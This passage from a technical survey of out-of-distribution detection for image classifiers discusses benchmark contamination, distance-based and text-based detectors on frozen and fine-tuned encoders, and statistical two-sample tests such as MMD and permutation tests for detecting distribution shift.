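Subtracting r from both sides gives the size of the error, p(q − r). The damage therefore depends on q as well as on the contaminated share, and later results suggest that q = 0.95 is often far too high. In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong classifier with self-supervised pretraining. The best result on the full Places set was an FPR@95 of 25.3%. If the audit's 59.5% holds for that set,

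0.253 = 0.405r + 0.595q

q is largest when r is zero, so it cannot exceed 0.253/0.595, or about 43%. Neither paper reports this limit, which is arithmetic on their two figures. It means that the detector rejected at least 57% of the contaminated pictures. Sampling error in the audit does not change the conclusion, because a contaminated share 5 points lower would raise the limit only to about 46%. With q = 0.95, no detector could have scored below 56.5% on Places.

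Several things could explain such a low q. The 95% figure applies to ImageNet's own validation pictures, in which the labelled object is usually the main subject. In a scene photograph, the ID object may be small, partly hidden or at the edge of the frame. A detector may also reject the picture because it looks unusual overall, even if the classifier would name the object correctly.

The choice of detector also matters. The 25.3% comes from NNGuide, which combines the classifier's scores with its embeddings and was the best of the 21 detectors on Places. Choosing the detector with the lowest measured rate on a contaminated set favours detectors with a low q, because rejecting a contaminated picture improves the score as much as rejecting a real outlier. This may be why the limit for NNGuide is so far below the 73% to 76% estimated for the ViT on the same collection, even though EVA02-L is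 the more accurate classifier.

Because q varies this much, correcting a published score requires rerunning the detector on clean pictures rather than inserting a standard value into the formula. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 2,715 pictures from eleven sets that passed inspection, and on these the best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR@95 of 12.2%. EVA02-L's best results on the eleven full sets average about 20%, weighted by each set's clean share. Contamination therefore still has a large effect on a recent classifier's scores, though a smaller one than q = 0.95 would imply.

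### New objects or a changed style

A detector may respond to style rather than content, even on a set free of ID objects. To compare the style changes in ImageNet-R with the new objects in ImageNet-OOD at similar distances from ImageNet-1k, Yang and colleagues split each set into 100 groups by distance, which they measured with an encoder trained on photographs from outside ImageNet. They then used a ResNet-50 classifier to compute each group's AUROC against ImageNet-1k and fitted a line relating AUROC to distance for each set.

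For Energy, a score that combines the outputs for all classes, the line for style changes started at an AUROC of 85.0% to 87.4% (95% confidence interval), and the line for new objects started at 75.5% to 77.9%. The intervals for ViM and ReAct, two other recent detectors, also did not overlap, but those for the plain confidence score did. These starting points are extrapolated to a distance of zero, so their exact values matter less than the pattern across groups at similar distances, which shows the same difference. The comparison also relies on a single encoder to measure whether a change of style and a change of object are equally large.

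A larger comparison averaged results over 13 convolutional networks. Each heading in the table below names the ID set first and the OOD set second. Max-Logit uses the highest class score before the softmax, ViM also uses the part of the embedding outside the main directions of the training data, and ASH-B modifies the embedding before the last layer.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k / OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R / ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch / ImageNet-OOD |
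|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |

The values in the last two columns are below 50%, so these detectors usually rated a photograph of a new object as more familiar than a drawing or other rendition of a known one. The newer detectors did worse at this than plain confidence. They beat confidence by up to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but on ImageNet-OOD none of the eight alternatives that Yang and colleagues tried beat it by more than 0.9 points. The researchers inspected the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject those resembling textures and ASH-B those resembling text, whatever the object.

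Style may not account for the whole difference between OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues chose ImageNet-OOD classes that share a direct parent with an ImageNet-1k class in the WordNet tree, such as "coffee maker" and "microwave". Part of the advantage may have disappeared because these classes are closer in meaning to the known ones.

A detector may be right to give a low score to a drawing that the classifier gets wrong, so Yang and colleagues counted only correctly classified pictures. They set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD and measured the share of correctly classified pictures it also rejected. On ImageNet-1k the rates were similar, at 18.0% for confidence and 22.2% for ViM. They were 41.9% and 68.8% on ImageNet-R, and 53.6% and 85.3% on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C.

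They also ran detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. These networks have learned no classes, so the detectors should do no better than chance, an AUROC of about 50%. AUROC was close to that on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors tended to flag heavily blurred images as OOD and to score noisy images as more in-distribution than ordinary ImageNet images. Some of the response to image quality therefore comes from the network's structure and the scoring rule rather than from anything learned.

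These experiments are strong evidence that style changes affect the detectors, at least with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. They do not cover frozen self-supervised encoders, whose embeddings may separate style and content differently.

### What inspection cannot settle

Inspectors can miss a small object, which makes the estimated contaminated share too low, or misidentify a species, which can make it too high or too low. The second look at ReImageNet's rejected pictures showed that the error can be large in the most confusing cases. It is probably much smaller for a cornfield or a zebra, but the audit's percentages still depend on human judgement, so their sampling error understates the uncertainty.

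Closer inspection would not resolve some disagreements, because they are about the classes themselves. Yang and colleagues found many pictures of "basin", which is not an ImageNet-1k class, impossible to tell apart from pictures of "lakeside", which is. The audit also left some pictures undecided. Counting all the undecided Places pictures as OOD would lower the contaminated share of Places to about 56%, and counting them all as ID would raise it to about 62%.

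Bitterwolf and colleagues count a picture as ID if any ID object is visible, even in the background, which suits a classifier that may name anything in the frame. Someone who wants to catch unfamiliar animals would prefer a detector that flags the flying fox even when oranges are also in the picture. If only the main subject counted, the ViT's acceptance of that picture would be a mistake, and much of the incidental contamination would no longer qualify. Most of the categorical contamination would remain, because the ID object is the main subject, as corn is in a picture of a cornfield.

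Checking the OOD images also doesn't fix errors in the ID set, which is used to set the threshold. The best detector for EVA02-L rejected 35% of the 655 outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k, and older evaluations would have counted those rejections as errors on ID images.

Correcting the validation set probably has only a small effect on the threshold. A threshold that accepts 95% of the validation pictures that Rozumnyi and colleagues kept as ID would accept between 92.7% and 94.7% of the original 50,000, depending on how many of the ambiguous ones it accepts. This range is also calculated here, not published. Reaching 95% on the original set would require a looser threshold, which would accept at least as many OOD pictures. FPR@95 values from before and after the correction are therefore not strictly comparable, even on an OOD set with no contamination.

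## Frozen embeddings tested on single images

The convolutional networks that reacted to style had learned from ImageNet-1k labels. A frozen self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2 learned without them, so its embeddings don't indicate which 1,000 classes count as in-distribution (ID). A detector has to get that information from a reference set of ID images, usually the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet-1k. Detectors differ in how they summarise the reference set and in whether they need its labels.

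### From an embedding to a score

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) detector keeps the whole reference set. It computes the embedding of every reference image once and usually scales each one to length 1. It then does the same for a new image x and measures the distance to the k-th closest reference embedding, z₍ₖ₎:

s(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

With the minus sign, a higher score still means "more likely ID". Using a k above 1 prevents a single odd reference image from making a new one look familiar. The method needs no labels, but it needs a lot of storage. For the largest DINOv2 encoder, whose embeddings have 1,536 numbers each, the reference set contains about 1.8 billion numbers. Zhang and colleagues add that storing embeddings of training images creates a privacy risk.

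The Mahalanobis detector replaces the stored images with averages. From the labelled reference set it computes the mean embedding μ_c of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how images typically spread around their own class mean. The squared distance to class c is

d_c(x)² = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

and the score is minus the smallest of these distances. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a displacement in directions where images of the same class hardly vary. The detector needs ID labels to compute the class means, and it works best if every class forms a single cloud of roughly the same shape. A "relative" version subtracts the distance to the mean of the whole reference set, so that an image loses less for being unusual in ways unrelated to any class.

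Mahalanobis++ scales every embedding to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. Embeddings can differ in length for reasons that have little to do with the object in the image, and a few very long ones can distort the covariance. After scaling, for example, the points (3, 1) and (6, 2) coincide because they lie in the same direction. This version needs the same labels as the original.

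ViM combines a distance with the outputs of a classifier. It finds the main directions in which the reference embeddings vary and measures the length r(x) of the part of a new embedding that lies outside them. It then multiplies r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the result is on average as large as the highest class score on the reference images, and treats it as the score of an extra, imaginary class. With class scores ℓ₁ to ℓ₁₀₀₀, the probability of that class is

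exp(α r(x)) / (exp(α r(x)) + exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ₁₀₀₀))

A high value marks the image as OOD. Finding the main directions takes no labels, but training the classifier does.

An invented example shows how kNN and Mahalanobis can disagree. Suppose a class has four reference images, and their two-dimensional embeddings, without scaling them to length 1, are (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0) and their variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, so the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (x, y) is x²/9 + y². Two new images, A and B, have embeddings at (0, 0) and (3, 3).

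| Image | Distance to nearest reference image | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Each reference image | 2 (to its nearest neighbour) | 2 |
| A, at (0, 0) | 3.16 | 0 |
| B, at (3, 3) | 2 | 10 |

A cut-off of 2 accepts all the reference images under either method. At that cut-off, kNN with k = 1 accepts B and rejects A, while Mahalanobis does the opposite. Rejecting A is correct if the class has two distinct appearances, such as open and closed umbrellas, and the gap between their embeddings belongs to some other object, as it may. If the gap exists only because the reference set is small, A should be accepted.

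A confidence score depends only on the outputs of a linear probe trained on labelled ID images. So does Energy, which sums the exponentials of all the class scores and takes the logarithm. An embedding of 1,536 numbers can change in at least 536 independent directions without affecting any of the probe's 1,000 outputs. A new object whose embedding differs from a known object's only in those directions gets the same confidence. A distance score can detect the difference, but it can also respond to changes in lighting or background that don't matter for the class.

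In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) criticise distance scores for a related reason, which is that images of dissimilar objects can have close embeddings. They trained a second network to rewrite the embeddings of a fixed vision transformer using a few active features from a large set, and recorded which features were typically active for each class. When the transformer misclassified iNaturalist pictures as plant pots, those pictures activated the same features as real plant pots, but more weakly and with less concentration on the main ones. Their detector therefore compares an image's feature activity with the typical pattern for its predicted class.

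### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

In an early comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested three ViT-B classifiers: a linear probe on frozen DINOv2, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet-1k labels, and CLIP, which classified images by comparing them with the class names. They used only the highest probability and the highest class score as detectors, because both also work with CLIP. The DINOv2 probe beat the ordinary network on near and far outliers, with and without restyled in-distribution images. CLIP clearly beat the ordinary network on far outliers, but its results on near outliers were mixed.

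That experiment included no distance scores, but the same benchmark tested them on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. kNN had an average AUROC of 90.2% on far outliers, against 85.2% for plain confidence, but only 71.1% on near ones, against 76.0%. ViM also did better than plain confidence on far outliers and worse on near ones. The original Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 55.4% on near outliers, barely better than chance.

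*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied kNN to frozen ViT-B encoders. It compared DINOv2 with its predecessor, with an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and with three models trained on image-text pairs. For the image-text models, it reported the best of four scores. DINOv2 with kNN had a mean FPR@95 of 29.3% over four sets, much lower than the other encoders. SigLIP, one of the image-text models, had 54.2%. NegPrompt, which adapts CLIP to the ID classes, did better than frozen DINOv2, at 23.0%.

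Zhao and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 preserves more visual detail because its training includes predicting hidden parts of an image, whereas a caption describes the image only as a whole. This is plausible, but the encoders were also pretrained on different images, and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

They then fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1k, training all its weights on the 1,000 classes. The table gives FPR@95 for each set. SUN, like Places, is a collection of scenes.

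| DINOv2 ViT-B | iNaturalist | Places | SUN | Textures | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, energy | 13.2% | 66.6% | 61.6% | 66.4% | 52.0% |
| Frozen, confidence | 9.1% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 52.3% | 40.9% |
| Frozen, kNN | 3.0% | 42.8% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| Fine-tuned, kNN | 5.7% | 43.3% | 36.4% | 28.0% | 28.3% |

They conclude that fine-tuning a foundation model does not help when the ID data has many classes, because the boundaries between known and unknown become too complex. The results support a weaker claim. Fine-tuning raised the error rate on three of the four sets, but by half a point or less on Places and SUN, and more than half of the Places pictures in the earlier audit showed ID objects. The error rate nearly doubled on iNaturalist, probably the cleanest of the four, but fell by 7 points on Textures, so the mean fell slightly. The paper also does not compare a frozen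 encoder with a plainly fine-tuned one on fewer classes, so it does not test whether the number of classes matters.

More elaborate fine-tuning by Zhao and colleagues did help, lowering the mean to 17.0%. They replaced the last block of the network with several copies, trained each copy on a group of similar classes, and blended training images by an amount that depended on how well the network already recognised the class.

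A further test used OpenImages for both the ID and OOD classes, which reduces differences in photographic style. With 1,000 known classes and another set of closely related classes as outliers, kNN on frozen DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 17.2%, compared with 29.9% for the best CLIP-based method.

Their reported FPR@95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 with kNN on ImageNet-O and NINCO needs confirmation. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a much larger DINOv2 encoder with 21 detectors, including kNN, and the best result on either set was about 30%. Neither paper explains the gap, and a smaller model with one fixed detector should not be expected to have a false positive rate about a third as high.

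### Detectors on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on the same difficult outliers, so the results can be compared directly. They trained linear probes on two frozen encoders from the same family, DINOv2-g (1.1 billion parameters) and the later DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion). They also tested fine-tuned classifiers, of which EVA02-L was the most accurate. The table gives FPR@95 on the 655 outliers for eight of the 21 detectors.

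| Detector | DINOv2-g, frozen | DINOv3-7B, frozen | EVA02-L, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 79.1% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Energy | 71.1% | 70.8% | 67.2% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 69.9% | 93.0% | 66.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 69.3% | 70.2% | 66.4% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 70.1% | 74.8% | 65.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 69.5% | 64.4% | 65.0% |
| ViM | 68.7% | 79.8% | 68.2% |

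Even with the detector that worked best for it, each model accepted most of the outliers: 68.7% for DINOv2-g, 64.4% for DINOv3-7B and 65.0% for EVA02-L.

kNN did worse than energy on both frozen encoders, whereas it did better in Zhao and colleagues' table. The choice of outliers may explain the difference. The nearest reference images to a tayra, a South American relative of the weasel, are likely to be weasels, and they may be as close to it as weasels are to one another. The ID classes include nothing this similar to textures or most plants. The two studies also used encoders of different sizes, which may contribute to the difference.

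The effect of scaling to length 1 also depended on the encoder. Scaling lowered the rate for the original Mahalanobis score by 18 points on DINOv3-7B but made almost no difference on DINOv2-g. A detector that works well on one frozen encoder can therefore fail on its successor.

EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ had an FPR@95 of 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The classifier and detector were the same, so the difference comes from the images. The three models' best results ranged from 16.9% to 29.3% on NINCO, a spread of 12 points, but differed by only about 4 points on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Better encoders have improved detection of clearly different objects much more than detection of near misses.

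These best results are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best of the 21 detectors by its score on the test set. Someone using DINOv3-7B would have to choose a detector before seeing the outliers and might choose the original Mahalanobis score, with its 93.0%. Zhang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by tuning each detector's settings on separate outliers. The finding that Fi-ImageNet-1k is difficult still holds, because a detector chosen without the test scores could only have done as well or worse. But choosing on the test set makes small differences between models unreliable. DINOv3-7B leads EVA02-L by 0.6 points, or about four pictures, and EVA02-L is ahead on AUROC, at 84.2% to 81.0%.

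Over the other 14 test sets, EVA02-L's best results averaged 21.2%, DINOv3-7B's 27.8% and DINOv2-g's 30.3%. The order varied between sets. DINOv3-7B did better than EVA02-L on Places (17.8% against 25.3%) but much worse on SSB Hard (51.4% against 33.1%) and ImageNet-OOD (38.4% against 18.8%). The classes in the last two sets come from ImageNet-21k, and EVA02-L's training used ImageNet-21k labels, so its advantage there may reflect pretraining overlap rather than any general benefit of fine-tuning.

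### Supplying names for the outliers

Models trained on images and text can use information that the other detectors lack, because they can compare a picture with any phrase. Let h(x) be the embedding of the picture and t the embedding of a name, both scaled to length 1. The models' similarity measure is

a(x, t) = exp(h(x)ᵀt / 0.01)

A detector given no other names can use only an image's similarities to the 1,000 ID class names. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight such models with seven scores based on these similarities. With the best score for each model, the mean FPR@95 was 77.8%, and no model got below 71.8%, so all eight did worse than the best supervised classifiers.

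A method called NegLabel adds names of things outside the ID classes, known as negative labels. It scores a picture by the share of its total similarity that goes to ID names:

s(x) = Σ_ID a(x, t) / (Σ_ID a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t))

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity h(x)ᵀt of 0.30 to "weasel" and much lower similarities to all other ID names (the numbers are invented). With only the ID names, "weasel" gets nearly all the probability, so the picture looks in-distribution. If the negative labels include "tayra", with a similarity of 0.33, its term is about 20 (e³) times as large as the term for "weasel". The ID share drops to about 1/21, or 5%, and the detector can reject the picture.

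The result depends heavily on which names go on the list.

| Names added | Number of names | Mean FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.8% |
| WordNet words far from all ID classes | 5,000 | 74.6% |
| Outliers that GPT-5.4 suggested for the whole class list | 500 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.4's suggestions of 20 lookalikes for each ID class | about 19,600 | 58.6% |
| The true names of the outliers | 522 | 13.8% |

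The third row uses EOE, a variant that also changes the formula slightly. With the lookalikes, the best model, SigLIP2-g, reached 51.3%, about 13 points below the best supervised result.

The number of names matters less than how close they are to the known classes. Adding the WordNet words to the lookalikes left the mean almost unchanged, at 58.8%. However, on the 13 other test sets where Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the two, the lookalikes alone did worse than WordNet, with a mean of 58.3% against 47.2%. On the iNaturalist plants, the figures were 40.4% for the lookalikes and 1.2% for WordNet. A list of lookalikes can leave out whole categories of things, and nobody knows in advance which kind of outlier a classifier will be given.

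The drop to 13.8% shows that these models' embeddings already contain most of the information needed to tell the outliers from the known classes. The difficulty is knowing which distinctions to look for, which a name specifies but distance alone does not. For example, a picture of an unfamiliar dog breed may be closer to the reference images than a badly lit picture of a known breed, yet only the first is OOD. The experiment supports this conclusion only for image-text models, since it did not include DINOv2 or DINOv3.

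The list of names came from the test set's answers, so the 13.8% does not measure how a usable detector would perform. Anyone who knew the 522 names in advance could add them to the classifier as ordinary classes, and the objects would no longer be unknown. A list made without those answers would contain thousands of irrelevant names and miss many relevant ones. The annotators also kept only pictures whose object they could name, which favours a method based on names.

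The 58.6% may also overstate performance somewhat. GPT-5.4 produced the lookalikes, and its descriptions had helped the annotators identify the outliers, so the set may over-represent pictures of objects that GPT-5.4 can name. Rozumnyi and colleagues do not test how much this affects the result.

### Higher accuracy and better detection

A possible objection is that none of these scores matter much, because more accurate classifiers will detect outliers better anyway. Vaze and colleagues found such a link between accuracy and the detection of new classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues' results also show one. In their extended comparison of classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and FPR@95 was −0.61, so more accurate models tended to accept fewer outliers. (A rank correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation.)

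But those classifiers also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, any of which could improve both accuracy and detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, removed these differences by comparing 56 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different recipes. They ran 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, ranging from NINCO to handwritten digits and artificial images.

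AUROC tended to rise with accuracy among models no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.2%), with a rank correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.08 among more accurate models and 0.04 across all models. Most of the less accurate models had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist deliberately altered images but usually lowers its accuracy. The rise among the less accurate models may therefore partly reflect this type of training.

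The slight fall in the upper range is weak evidence that higher accuracy does harm, and the safer reading is that the link disappears above the baseline. Krumpl and colleagues give p-values far below 0.001 for all three correlations, but a correlation of 0.04 could not be significant with only 56 independent models. The calculation must count each combination of model and detector or test set separately, although results from the same model are related.

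Their explanation is that some of the methods recent recipes use to raise accuracy blend two training images and their labels. This compresses the embeddings and narrows the range of the highest class scores, so known and unknown images overlap more. Performance fell most for detectors that rely on outputs or particular activations, and was more stable for those based on distances. Other changes to training can improve both accuracy and detection. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of the same image, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6% and the ASH detector's near-outlier AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2%.

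In three pairs of models that Rozumnyi and colleagues compared, models with similar accuracy differed in how well they detected out-of-distribution images. Two ViT-Bs of the same size, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k, had accuracies of 89.3% and 89.6%, but the more accurate one was the worse detector, with a best FPR@95 of 77.1% against 69.0%. In two pairs of CLIP models, an extra stage of training on a 12,000-class subset of ImageNet lowered FPR@95 by 3.4 points on average, while accuracy rose by less than one point.

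Krumpl and colleagues did not test large frozen encoders, but the objection has a further problem there. A better linear probe can raise accuracy without changing the embeddings, so the kNN and Mahalanobis scores stay the same. Fine-tuning does change the embeddings, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it raised DINOv2's accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0% and lowered the mean FPR@95 by less than one point.

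## The statistics of testing a batch of embeddings

The kNN and Mahalanobis detectors score each new embedding separately, whereas a batch detector uses a two-sample test to compare a group of new embeddings with a reference group. The reference images come from a distribution P and the new images from a distribution Q, and the null hypothesis is that P = Q. The test computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the groups, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below the significance level α. When P = Q, a valid test raises a false alarm with probability at most α. Its power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when P and Q differ. Tests on small groups often have low power, so a p-value above α is not evidence that nothing has changed.

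### Maximum mean discrepancy

A shift can change how embeddings spread or cluster without moving their average, so comparing averages is not enough. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed a statistic for this problem, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is the largest gap between a function's average on P and its average on Q, over a family of smooth functions. The family comes from a kernel k(x, y), which measures the similarity of two points, and the squared MMD then reduces to three averages:

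MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. If P = Q, points are as similar across the groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

The usual choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

The kernel equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if P = Q. Some other kernels lack this property. For example, with a polynomial kernel of degree two, MMD is zero for any two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

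Given m reference points and n new ones, the unbiased estimate is

MMD²ᵤ = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out each point's comparison with itself, which would always equal 1 and would inflate the similarity within each group. Over repeated samples, the estimate averages to the true MMD², so some estimates are negative when the true value is zero.

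The width σ sets the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. If σ is tiny, all distinct points have a similarity near 0, and if it is huge, they all have a similarity near 1. The estimate approaches zero in both cases. Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, which they describe as a compromise and a heuristic. This width is based on the scale of the data, not on the shift, so it may be far too large if the embeddings form well-separated clusters and only the shape of each cluster changes.

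Papers also apply the rule differently. The kernel formula printed in Rabanser and colleagues divides the squared distance by the median distance, and the one in Roschewitz and colleagues divides it by twice the median distance. Neither formula squares the median, so multiplying every embedding by 10 would change the result.

### A worked example with four points

Suppose the reference embeddings are 0 and 1, the new ones are 2 and 3, and the kernel is exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points. The two points in each group are 1 apart, which gives a similarity of 0.607. The four pairs across the groups have similarities of 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, with an average of 0.222. So

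MMD²ᵤ = 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 = 0.77

This number is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the kernel. Setting σ to the median distance, 1.5, would give 0.72 for the same points.

A permutation test provides the comparison. If P = Q, the labels "reference" and "new" are arbitrary, so any other division of the points into groups of the same sizes was equally likely. Four points, for example, can be split into two pairs in only three ways.

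| Split | MMD²ᵤ |
|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {2, 3}, as observed | 0.77 |
| {0, 3} and {1, 2} | −0.12 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | −0.64 |

The p-value is 1/3, the share of splits with a value at least as large as the observed one. It could not be smaller even if the new points were 1,000 and 1,001. Three points per group allow 10 splits and a minimum p-value of 10%. Four per group allow 35 splits and a minimum of 2.9%, so with groups of equal size, a p-value below 5% requires at least four images per group.

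Larger groups have too many splits to list, so software shuffles the labels at random. If b of w shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1), as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows for shuffles that all give different splits. The added 1 counts the observed split, which is one of the possible splits. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that many programs omit it, which understates the p-value by about 1/w and can make it zero.

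The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, there are about 3.1 million pairs, but the software can compute their similarities once and reuse them for every shuffle. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) presents a test that is hundreds of times faster but loses a factor of about √2 in power. Gretton and colleagues also describe a version whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of images. It needs more images to reach the same power, so it suits users with plenty of data and little computing time.

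### Why the embeddings are first reduced

Roschewitz and colleagues reduce each embedding to 32 numbers before computing MMD, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Rabanser and colleagues also use 32 dimensions, because kernel tests lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

Suppose every dimension is independent noise with variance 1, and a shift moves the new images by 2 units along one dimension. The squared distance between two images from the same group averages 2D, where D is the number of dimensions, and the shift adds 4 to this average for pairs across the groups. The squared distances have a standard deviation of about √(8D). With 32 dimensions, this is 16, so the increase of 4 is a quarter of a standard deviation. With 2,048 dimensions, it is 128, and the same increase is about 3% of a standard deviation.

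The reduction helps only if the shift lies in the directions it keeps. Principal components preserve the directions with the most variation, but a new scanner may shift the embeddings in a direction with little. A test can also work in high dimension. On gene-activity measurements with 12,600 dimensions and only 25 samples, Gretton and colleagues' test missed the difference between healthy and tumour tissue in about 1% of repetitions. That difference presumably affected many dimensions at once, unlike the shift in the calculation above.

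### Training a classifier to tell old from new

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) analyses a test that doesn't need a hand-chosen kernel. The user labels the reference images 0 and an equal number of new images 1, shuffles them, and trains a classifier on one part to predict the label. The test statistic is the classifier's accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution (P = Q), the classifier can only guess, and the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with success probability 1/2.

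With n held-out images, the accuracy then has a standard error of 1/(2√n). For n = 200 this is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 55.8% is significant at the 5% level. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 60%, the formula gives a power of 89% with 200 held-out images and 64% with 100. Every image used for training is unavailable for the test, but a classifier with too little training data will have a smaller ε.

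The result is easy to interpret because the classifier's accuracy, say 60%, measures how well it can tell the two groups apart. The images it most confidently labels "new" also show what has changed. Roschewitz and colleagues point out the main drawback, which is that every new batch needs its own classifier. On frozen embeddings, a single linear layer may be enough. Training it takes less computation but still uses up part of the batch.

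### Learning the kernel

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) show in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* that the accuracy test is a form of MMD. Its kernel gives two images a similarity of 1/4 if the classifier puts both on one particular side of its boundary, and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and 1/2. But the kernel doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so an image barely over the boundary counts as much as one far past it.

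Their own kernel keeps more information:

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] q(x, y)

The network φ computes features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, q is a Gaussian kernel on the original inputs, and ε is a number between 0 and 1 (not the ε in the power formula). φ, ε and the kernel widths are trained jointly to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximises power in large samples. The resulting kernel can be narrow in one part of the space and wide in another, whereas an ordinary Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere.

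The user has to learn the kernel on one part of the data and run the permutation test on the rest. Otherwise the kernel would be tuned to accidental differences between the two original groups but not to those between the shuffled groups. Liu and colleagues' theory suggests that the share used for training should shrink as the dataset grows. Their printed algorithm omits the added 1 from the p-value, so implementations should restore it.

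The extra flexibility can help detect subtle shifts. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set meant to follow the same collection procedure as CIFAR-10, and the paper that introduced it reports a classifier-based test that found no significant difference between the two. The learned kernel detected a difference in 74% of repetitions, compared with 45% for the accuracy test. But like the classifier, it has to be trained again for every batch, which is inconvenient for a hospital that checks its images every day.

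### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection (BBSD) avoids this training by comparing the outputs of the classifier already in use. Lipton and colleagues introduced it for prevalence shift. Because each class still looks the same, the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate as before, so the distribution of its predictions ŷ is

Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) Q(y)

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. At a prevalence of 10% it flags 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% of all patients, and at a prevalence of 20% it flags 24%. The same formula gives the prevalence from the rate of flags, unless the classifier flags both kinds of patient equally often, in which case the rate is the same at every prevalence. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that the distribution of predictions shifts if and only if the class proportions do, provided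 the matrix of error rates is invertible and no entirely new class appears.

Rabanser and colleagues apply the idea to the predicted probabilities. For each class, they run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the cumulative distributions of that class's probability in the two groups. Its statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves:

Z = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

If the reference points are 0 and 1 and the new points are 2 and 3, the gap is 1, the largest possible value, because all the reference points lie below all the new ones. The exact p-value is still 1/3, for the same reason as before.

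Running one test per class raises the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, K, and reports a shift only if the smallest p-value is below α/K. With α = 0.05 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, the cut-off is 0.00005. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below α however the tests depend on each other, but it can lose power unnecessarily. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, give the example of two classes, where the probabilities sum to 1 and the two KS tests are therefore the same test. Bonferroni then limits false alarms to 2.5% when 5% was allowed. They instead compare random halves of the reference data 100 times and use the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the cut-off.

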